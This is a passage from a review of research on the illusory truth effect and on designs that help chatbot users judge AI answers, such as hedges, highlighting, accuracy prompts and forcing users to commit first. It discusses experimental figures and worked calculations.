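A veracity cue is a label, source rating, correction or other signal, given with a statement, that indicates whether the statement is true. In the meta-analysis, these cues had much larger effects than general warnings. With no cue, the illusory truth effect was 0.43 (0.36 to 0.50, from 287 effect sizes). When a cue during the exposure phase marked a statement as false, the effect was −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03, from 40 effect sizes), meaning that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

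The effect was larger, at 0.70, when a cue indicated that the statement was true. However, the difference from having no cue disappeared when Ye and colleagues used other plausible values for statistics that articles had not reported.

Ye and colleagues also compared types of false cue, including epistemic qualifiers, such as "it is unlikely that", and source cues, which tell people, for example, that every statement in a woman's voice is false. Feedback came either right after each statement or at the end of the exposure phase.

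| Sign that a statement is false | Reported figure (95% interval) | Effect sizes | Illusory truth effect if the figure is a change from 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.04 (−0.29 to 0.38) | 5 | 0.47 |
| Epistemic qualifier | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.29) | 7 | −0.14 |
| Source cue | −0.73 (−0.95 to −0.50) | 16 | −0.30 |
| Immediate feedback | −0.91 (−1.44 to −0.39) | 2 | −0.48 |
| Delayed feedback | −1.12 (−1.51 to −0.73) | 7 | −0.69 |

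The article presents the reported figures as effect sizes, but they are probably changes from the effect without a cue. Their average, weighted by the number of estimates, is about −0.68. This is close to the difference of −0.66 that Ye and colleagues found between false cues and no cue, and far from the effect of −0.18 for false cues overall. The last column therefore treats the figures as changes.

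If 0.04 is the change that labels made to the illusory truth effect, they left it almost as it was, which matches Ye and colleagues' conclusion that labels had no reliable effect. If 0.04 were instead the size of the illusory truth effect for labelled statements, labels would have almost eliminated it.

The ranking of the cues is tentative, because no type has more than 16 estimates and immediate feedback has only two. Ye and colleagues report only one reliable difference between types, between delayed feedback and epistemic qualifiers, and they did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

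The weak average result for labels comes from only a handful of estimates and may partly reflect the labels' wording, so it doesn't show what a clear label can do. Ye and colleagues report that labeling a claim as disputed by fact-checkers had little impact, while an explicit label such as "false" eliminated the effect. A reader can take "disputed" to mean that people disagree, which is true of many accurate claims.

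Memory may also limit how well labels work. A label shown during exposure can help at the test only if the reader recalls it or if it changed how she stored the claim. Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of a source's reliability may depend on whether people recall it when they judge. This could explain why source cues worked so well on average but did not stop the effect in *Reading is believing*. With a simple rule such as "every statement in a woman's voice is false", people can know whether a claim is true. An unreliable source only makes a claim less likely to be true, and the students often could not remember who had said what.

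### Corrections after reading

Delayed feedback, the meta-analysis's closest equivalent to a later correction, had the largest effect in the table, based on seven estimates. But this feedback came at the end of the exposure phase, so the result does not show what happens when a correction arrives the next day.

A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, so researchers have worried that corrections make falsehoods more familiar and therefore more believable. Ye and colleagues conclude that the evidence gives less reason for concern than researchers once thought. Repetition makes a claim seem only slightly more true, so a clear statement that the claim is false can easily outweigh this effect.

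Chatbot users may never get a correction, because usually no one else reads their private chats. A newspaper, by contrast, can print a correction for all its readers.

### Learning that an assistant is often wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount a chatbot that misleads them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

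In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers recorded how often people switched to its side. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

| Experiment | Feedback | Switched if the model had always been right | Switched if it had always been wrong |
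|---|---|---|---|
| First, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, 106 students | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, 97 students | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a record of four errors out of four made no reliable difference. The third experiment provides the best evidence because the researchers randomly assigned feedback. It was also a harder test for the model, which had to talk people out of a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% confident in. In the first two experiments, the last question was one people had felt unsure about.

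Feedback helped less when readers were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% of people still switched after watching the model fail four times in a row, well above the roughly 40% the researchers would expect if people changed their minds at random.

The instructions in the first three experiments, and probably the fourth, told participants that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. This warning is close to a chatbot's standing disclaimer, and it did not stop a model that was always wrong from persuading 89% of people in the second experiment. But because everyone got the warning, the experiments cannot show how much it reduced the effect.

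Participants without feedback could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they switched 83% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 53% if it argued for a wrong one. At the end, they also said that the model that was always wrong had made more errors. But even though they rejected many of its claims, they were just as open to its next one.

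Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high, and that evidence of errors lowered it more than evidence of accuracy raised it. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation with the model and saw only a message giving its answer, without an argument. Feedback affected these participants too. After four wrong messages, 6% of them followed the fifth, compared with 25% after four right ones. People seem to have learned how well the model's advice predicted the right answer, as Unkelbach's participants learned how well ease of processing predicted truth.

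Feedback showing that an assistant has been reliable makes people more likely to believe its next error. A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. In both groups, its final answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. For human advisers, the record made little difference (51% and 45%).

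These models were meant to persuade, and ordinary chatbots aren't wrong every time. When a chatbot is wrong only occasionally, people have even less chance to learn when to doubt it, unless something marks the doubtful answers.

### Answers that express uncertainty

A chatbot can warn users about a single answer by saying it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 Americans. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from an "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these AI answers were wrong.

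One group saw only plain answers. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A computer chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
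|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, and the differences from plain answers were not significant. People who saw no AI answers still did best, and nearly all of them (92.9%) searched the web.

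Random hedges made people more accurate even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They may have prompted people to look elsewhere. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. Prompting people to check helped in this setting because so many of the answers were wrong.

The benefit depends on that error rate. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

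| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If p is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the average gain in points is:

gain = 8.4p − 3.0(1 − p)

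First-person hedges improve people's accuracy only when more than about 26% of answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ 11.4). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, a first-person hedge on every answer would lower their accuracy by about 2 points, and an impersonal one by about 9. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they support hedging only answers that are fairly likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research from the same period which found that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt were poorly matched to their accuracy.

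For a hedge to work, readers also have to take it as a sign of doubt about the answer. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was protecting itself from blame or trying to seem human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as legal caution has little reason to check the answer, and constant hedging could encourage that reading until a hedge is no more useful than a disclaimer attached to every answer.

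Hedges may also lead people to open the sources under an answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot with six participants, who checked the source 70% of the time when the answer had a hedge and 30% when it did not. The pilot is too small to establish the effect, but it justifies a proper experiment.

### Highlighting doubtful phrases

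An answer often mixes true and false details, and a hedge covers the whole answer, while highlighting can mark each phrase separately. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants saw a question about which films Beyoncé has starred in, an answer that was about half wrong, and a source text with the facts. They rated the plain answer first, then six versions that marked how well each part agreed with the source.

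Some designs coloured everything on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added a numerical score. Each design had one version that marked whole phrases and another that marked single terms. The second experiment used questions about medicine and human resources.

All six versions raised trust in the system in the first experiment, from 2.63 on a 7-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62, and five of the six raised it in the second. Participants preferred the version with colour on every phrase. They found it easier to check than the plain answer in the first experiment, but not reliably easier in the second. Numbers on single terms made checking harder in the second experiment, probably because there were many more terms to mark.

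Higher trust may not be the right response to an answer that is half wrong. Do and colleagues point out that most participants had already noticed that the plain answer was inaccurate, and their trust rose when the system flagged its own errors. Trust fell among the few who had first rated the answer accurate, 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. The researchers suggest that highlighting may therefore bring trust closer to the level the system warrants.

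This comparison is weak evidence, because people who give unusually high ratings the first time tend to give lower ones the second time, whatever happens in between. The experiments also did not measure whether highlighting helped people catch errors. Everyone had the source text and could have found the errors without highlighting. In ordinary use, a reader without a source would depend on the highlighting.

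The value of highlighting depends on how well it separates true claims from false ones. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and a detector flags 60% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On average, it flags 6 false claims and 4.5 true ones, so a flagged claim has a 57% chance of being false. The flags help the reader decide which claims to check, whereas a standing disclaimer would leave her with a 10% chance of error for every claim.

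The remaining 89.5 claims have no flag, and four of them are false. Their error rate has fallen from 10% to about 4.5%, so a reader can reasonably trust them a little more, but it would be a mistake to treat a missing flag as proof that someone has checked the claim. Green highlighting encourages this mistake more directly, because it marks a claim as true.

Do and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the scores for the first experiment by hand and calculating those for the second by comparing the answer with a version they knew to be correct. A real system has no correct version to compare with. They also describe related work on code, in which highlighting the parts a model was uncertain about helped programmers make more focused edits, but another analysis found no correlation between a model's confidence and the actual errors in its code.

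## Whether checking and reflection reduce the effect

Even without a warning or label from someone else, readers can ask themselves whether a claim is true. The evidence that this helps is much stronger when they ask on first reading the claim than when they ask later, while deciding whether to believe it.

### Judging truth at first reading

In most experiments on illusory truth, people first read the statements while sorting them by topic or rating how interesting they are, which keeps their minds off accuracy. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) instead had half of their participants rate how true each statement was the first time they read it. Psychologists call this an accuracy focus.

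The first experiment tested 103 people online with false versions of facts that most people know, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Immediately after the exposure phase, participants rated the truth of repeated and new statements from 1 to 6. Those who had rated how interesting the statements were during exposure gave repeated falsehoods an average of 2.85 and new ones 2.69. Those who had rated truth during exposure gave repeated falsehoods 2.69 and new ones 2.74, a difference too small to be reliable.

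Rating truth took longer than rating interest (5.6 seconds per statement against 4.1), so the extra time might explain the result. Rating truth might also have made people more sceptical of everything. Brashier and colleagues therefore added obscure facts to the next three experiments. If an accuracy focus works by making people search their memory, it should help only when they already know the relevant fact. The last two experiments also tested each participant's knowledge with multiple-choice questions that included a "don't know" option. The table shows how many points higher people rated repeated falsehoods than new ones in these two experiments.

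| Gap between reading and test | Task at first reading | Falsehoods about facts the person knew | Falsehoods about facts the person did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (68 students) | Rate interest | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| None (68 students) | Rate truth | −0.12 (not reliable) | 0.15 |
| Two days (89 students) | Rate interest | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Two days (89 students) | Rate truth | −0.09 (not reliable) | 0.17 |

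When people first rated statements for truth, the effect disappeared for falsehoods they had the knowledge to reject, but not for the others. This suggests that people neglect their knowledge partly because they are not asked whether a statement is true. The question seems to make them consult what they know, whether they normally rely on ease or on knowledge first. The researchers analysed only the false statements, so the experiments do not show whether the task also made people doubt true ones.

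Working as a content moderator did not by itself protect people from the illusory truth effect in a study by Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. They tested employees, mostly in India and the Philippines, of a company that reviews posts for technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting some headlines about COVID-19 were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

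Lin and colleagues then asked some people to rate accuracy at first reading. This removed the effect for false headlines in general samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, and it also protected a second group of 239 moderators. These large preregistered experiments went beyond the Western student samples that dominate the field, so they add a good deal to the case for asking people to focus on accuracy.

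Tasks that resemble judging truth may also reduce the effect of repetition somewhat. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier experiments on headlines. Repetition had a larger effect when people first rated how funny the headlines were than when they first rated how willing they were to share them. The researchers speculate that deciding whether to share a headline draws on some of the same cues as deciding whether it is true.

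In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the task in the exposure phase is one of the features that matter most.

| Task in the exposure phase | Illusory truth effect, g (95% interval) | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Judging truth | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 78 |
| An unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) | 213 |
| Reading or listening only | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) | 73 |

The difference between judging truth and doing an unrelated task was still 0.32 after the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. Extra reading time is unlikely to explain it, because experiments that showed each statement for more than five seconds in the exposure phase found larger effects than those with shorter exposures. However, this result was not stable across the researchers' checks.

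### What the smaller effect means

The illusory truth effect is the difference between people's ratings of repeated and new statements, so it can disappear without their beliefs becoming more accurate. Suppose people give unfamiliar statements an average truth rating of 4.1. If they remember their ratings and repeat them at the test, the repeated statements will average 4.1, and so will the new ones. The effect is then zero, although people believe each false statement as much as they did when they first read it. Focusing on accuracy stops repetition from increasing belief, but it can't correct a mistaken first judgment.

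There is some evidence that people do fall back on their earlier judgments. In the second advertising experiment by Bell and colleagues, the effect disappeared when 519 people judged the claims at first reading, although nobody could have known anything about the invented products. If focusing on accuracy worked only by bringing knowledge to mind, the effect should have remained, as it did for the obscure facts in the table.

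Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes store a "true" or "false" tag with a statement when they judge it, and later retrieve the tag instead of relying on how easy the statement is to process. When participants judged statements on first reading, they rated those labelled as advertising as less true, and they still did so at the later test, without the labels. In the first experiment, where people only read the statements at first, the labels made no reliable difference at the test. The lasting effect of the labels was very small, so the tags can explain only part of the result.

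The researchers tested another explanation. In earlier experiments on accuracy focus, half of the statements were true and half false, so people who judged them one by one might have learned that having seen a statement before was unrelated to its truth. But the effect was absent whether most of the statements came from advertising or from scientific studies, which counts against this explanation.

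It is still unclear why tags did not protect people from the obscure falsehoods in Brashier and colleagues' experiments. Those participants judged 100 statements in the exposure phase, not 60, and were told not to worry about matching their earlier ratings. Both would make the earlier verdicts matter less, but nobody has shown that either explains the difference.

The sources also disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Ye and colleagues write that it disappears after about two days, but one of the two papers they cite for this, by Brashier and colleagues, found that it was still there after two days for facts people knew. Bell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week for statements whose truth people were unlikely to know. These results fit together if people can use what they know to reject a claim again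 later, but have to remember their earlier verdict when the claim is unfamiliar.

### Thinking harder when judging

Experiments on illusory truth ask people at the test whether the statements are true, and the effect appears anyway, so asking then seems to be too late to prevent it. Researchers have therefore tried to make people think harder during the test by asking them to be careful, giving them more time or paying them.

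Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, asked 113 students to judge whether repeated and new statements were true. Some had to give their first intuition and others to be careful and accurate. Half of each group also had to keep a string of letters and numbers in mind while judging. The table gives the share of statements that each group judged true.

| Instruction | Memory task while judging | Repeated | New | Difference |
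|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intuition | Yes | 75.8% | 42.3% | 33.5 points |
| First intuition | No | 85.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 points |
| Be careful | Yes | 80.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 points |
| Be careful | No | 70.8% | 46.1% | 24.7 points |

The effect was smaller only for people who were trying to be careful and could give the task their full attention. Even for them it was large, and the experiment did not track which statements were true, so it cannot show that careful judges were more accurate. The evidence for the reduction is also fairly weak, because the groups averaged fewer than 30 people.

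Time alone seems to matter less. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.42 when people had five seconds or less to judge each statement and 0.37 when they had unlimited time, which is not a reliable difference. Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some participants had to answer within 650 milliseconds of being asked, while others were told to take their time and think carefully. Repetition swayed both groups by about the same amount. However, the statements were obscure, so people with more time had little knowledge to draw on.

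Paying people for correct answers did not reduce the illusory truth effect in Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*. The 321 participants were in three groups. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score on 120 statements was worth 12 euros. A second group had half as much at stake, and a third had nothing.

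People playing for money took 4.2 to 4.3 seconds per statement, compared with 3.8 for the others, but were no more accurate. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 12.1 percentage points when money was at stake and by 13.4 when it was not. This difference was barely significant and came from an unplanned analysis. It fell just short of significance when the researchers excluded two people who had answered "false" to everything.

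Accuracy was only 52.1% in the group that could earn 12 euros, against 50% for guessing. Their average winnings would have been about 50 cents:

120 × €0.10 × (0.521 − 0.479) ≈ €0.50

Participants wanted the money but knew too little to earn it. The experiment shows that effort does not stop people from using repetition as a cue when they have no better one. It is weaker evidence about people who have relevant knowledge but aren't using it.

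For such people, the Vanderbilt experiment described earlier, *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, is more informative. Its motivating prompt made no difference even though the 668 participants judged false versions of commonly known facts, but the researchers concede the prompt may have been too weak. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports a similar failure in research by Brashier, who offered people a $1 bonus for accuracy. In a second experiment she reminded participants of the bonus repeatedly, in case those in the first had forgotten it, but the result was the same.

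Asking readers whether each claim is true when they first read it reduces the effect much more than generally encouraging them to be accurate. Readers who want to be accurate still have to notice which statements need checking, and they have little reason to question one that feels familiar.

### People who like to think

De keersmaecker and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect did not depend on people's intelligence or cognitive style. Analytic people, who enjoy thinking problems through and distrust their first answer, were no less affected than others. Garcia-Marques and colleagues cite older studies with the same result for need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The $1 bonus did not help analytic thinkers more than anyone else.

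In Lin and colleagues' data, analytic moderators were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but repetition still raised their ratings. In the Philippine sample, repetition had less influence on analytic people, but the difference was tiny and the analysis was unplanned. Analytic thinking may therefore help people tell true headlines from false ones without removing the extra belief that comes from repetition.

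These null results are weaker than they look, because researchers may not be able to measure how prone an individual is to the effect. A German dissertation, *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, found that people who showed a large effect on one occasion were hardly more likely than others to show a large one on the next. Either susceptibility is not a stable trait or the usual experiments measure it very badly. Poor measurement hides real relationships:

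observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a measure ranks people. Suppose the true correlation between analytic thinking and susceptibility is a strong −0.5. If the thinking-style questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the susceptibility measure has a reliability of 0.1, researchers would see a correlation of only −0.14, and a study of 100 people would usually miss it.

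### Whether people notice that repetition sways them

Readers can correct for a bias only if they know about it. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict how much repetition would affect their own judgments and other people's. In the third and largest experiment, participants underestimated the effect, and did so more for themselves than for others. The difference between self and others is less certain, because the first two experiments did not clearly show it.

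Experiments by Garcia-Marques and colleagues give indirect support, because careful participants overcorrected for colour contrast but not for repetition. The researchers suggest that people see ease that comes from meaning as a fair reason to believe a claim, but see ease that comes from colour as irrelevant. If so, a reader may know that she has heard a claim before and still see nothing to correct.

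### Fonts that are hard to read

People might be more careful when text is harder to read. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Schwarz that asked, "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" Most people know that Jonah was the one swallowed, but many answer "a whale" without noticing the mistake. They were more likely to miss it when the question was in an easy-to-read font.

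The best-known evidence that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully comes from *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007). In the study, 40 students solved three short maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of the students who read the problems in a normal font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font. The result became popular because it seemed to offer an easy way to make people think.

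The finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve maths problems did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found that, across all of them, the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. Hard-to-read fonts made people slightly slower, but the researchers found little sign of better reasoning and no type of participant or setting in which the fonts helped. The replications concern the maths problems, so they do not directly overturn the finding about Joshua, but they remove the main reason to expect it to generalise.

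The 62 students in the colour experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues also spent longer on hard-to-read statements (8.0 seconds each, compared with 7.5 for easy ones) without becoming more doubtful overall. The average truth rating was 4.22 for both. People who struggle to read a sentence spend the extra time reading it, so making AI answers harder to read would be a poor safeguard. It would also make a wrong figure or a contradiction harder to spot.

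### Steps that make chatbot users check

Designers can build checking into the software instead of relying on the reader to do it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI adviser. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some had to ask for it. The researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and force people to think.

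The steps reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that uses users' ratings to improve its chatbot would therefore have an incentive to remove the steps that protect those users.

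Making users commit to their own answer before they read the chatbot's is the most natural of these steps, but it differs slightly from an accuracy focus, which makes them judge a claim as they read it. Users can compare their own answer with the chatbot's, but the comparison is useful only if they know enough about the subject.

A persuasive chatbot can change people's minds even after they have committed to an answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants all answered before the conversation, yet in one experiment most of them switched sides even after the model had been wrong every time. They had felt unsure of their first answers, and people easily give up answers they have little confidence in.

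Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also had people answer first. Their 400 participants tried logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, then received advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers tested three changes to the advice meant to reduce reliance on it. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model.

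A step that makes people less willing to accept any answer reduces overreliance because they accept fewer wrong answers, but they also accept fewer right ones. If the chatbot is usually right, this can lead them to reject more right answers than wrong ones, as the arithmetic on hedged answers showed. Experiments on these steps therefore need to include both right and wrong answers and report the results for each.

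Another risk of delays is that a pause before the answer might raise trust in it, as the preference for slow-loading answers on Scale AI's leaderboard suggests. A pause after the answer can at least be used to have the reader answer a question.

The experiments on accuracy focus suggest that chatbots should ask users, "How likely is this to be right?" Many instead ask users to mark an answer with a thumb up or down, which is closer to rating how interesting a statement is than to rating whether it is true. The extra question would take little time. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, rating truth took only 1.5 seconds longer per statement than rating interest. But the benefit would probably be largest for claims the user already knows something about. For other claims, the question might preserve a first impression that the answer's polish had already shaped.

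Users who know nothing about a claim can learn about it by checking a source. The experiment on links by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gives a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

Suppose links change a reader's agreement with one-sentence answers as much as they did in that study, lowering it by 10 points for wrong answers and raising it by about 6 for right ones, and that she spends an extra half minute on each answer. Over 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, she would spend 50 more minutes reading and accept one fewer wrong answer and five or six more right ones. That could be well worth it for a medical decision but hardly ever for a pub quiz. Most participants never opened a link, so the average also hides a large difference between those who checked and those who did not.

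Requiring everyone to open a source would not necessarily bring the same benefit to people who would not have chosen to open one. Those who chose to click were probably the most curious or doubtful, which may also explain why trust was lower among people who checked citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Someone who opens a source only to unlock a button may learn nothing from it.

Readers with limited time do better to check the claims most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, a detector flags 10 or 11 of a chatbot's 100 claims. A reader who checks only the flagged claims would find six of the ten errors, compared with about one if she checked the same number at random. This benefit depends entirely on the detector, because an answer's confident tone or neat layout can't show her which claims are likely to be false.
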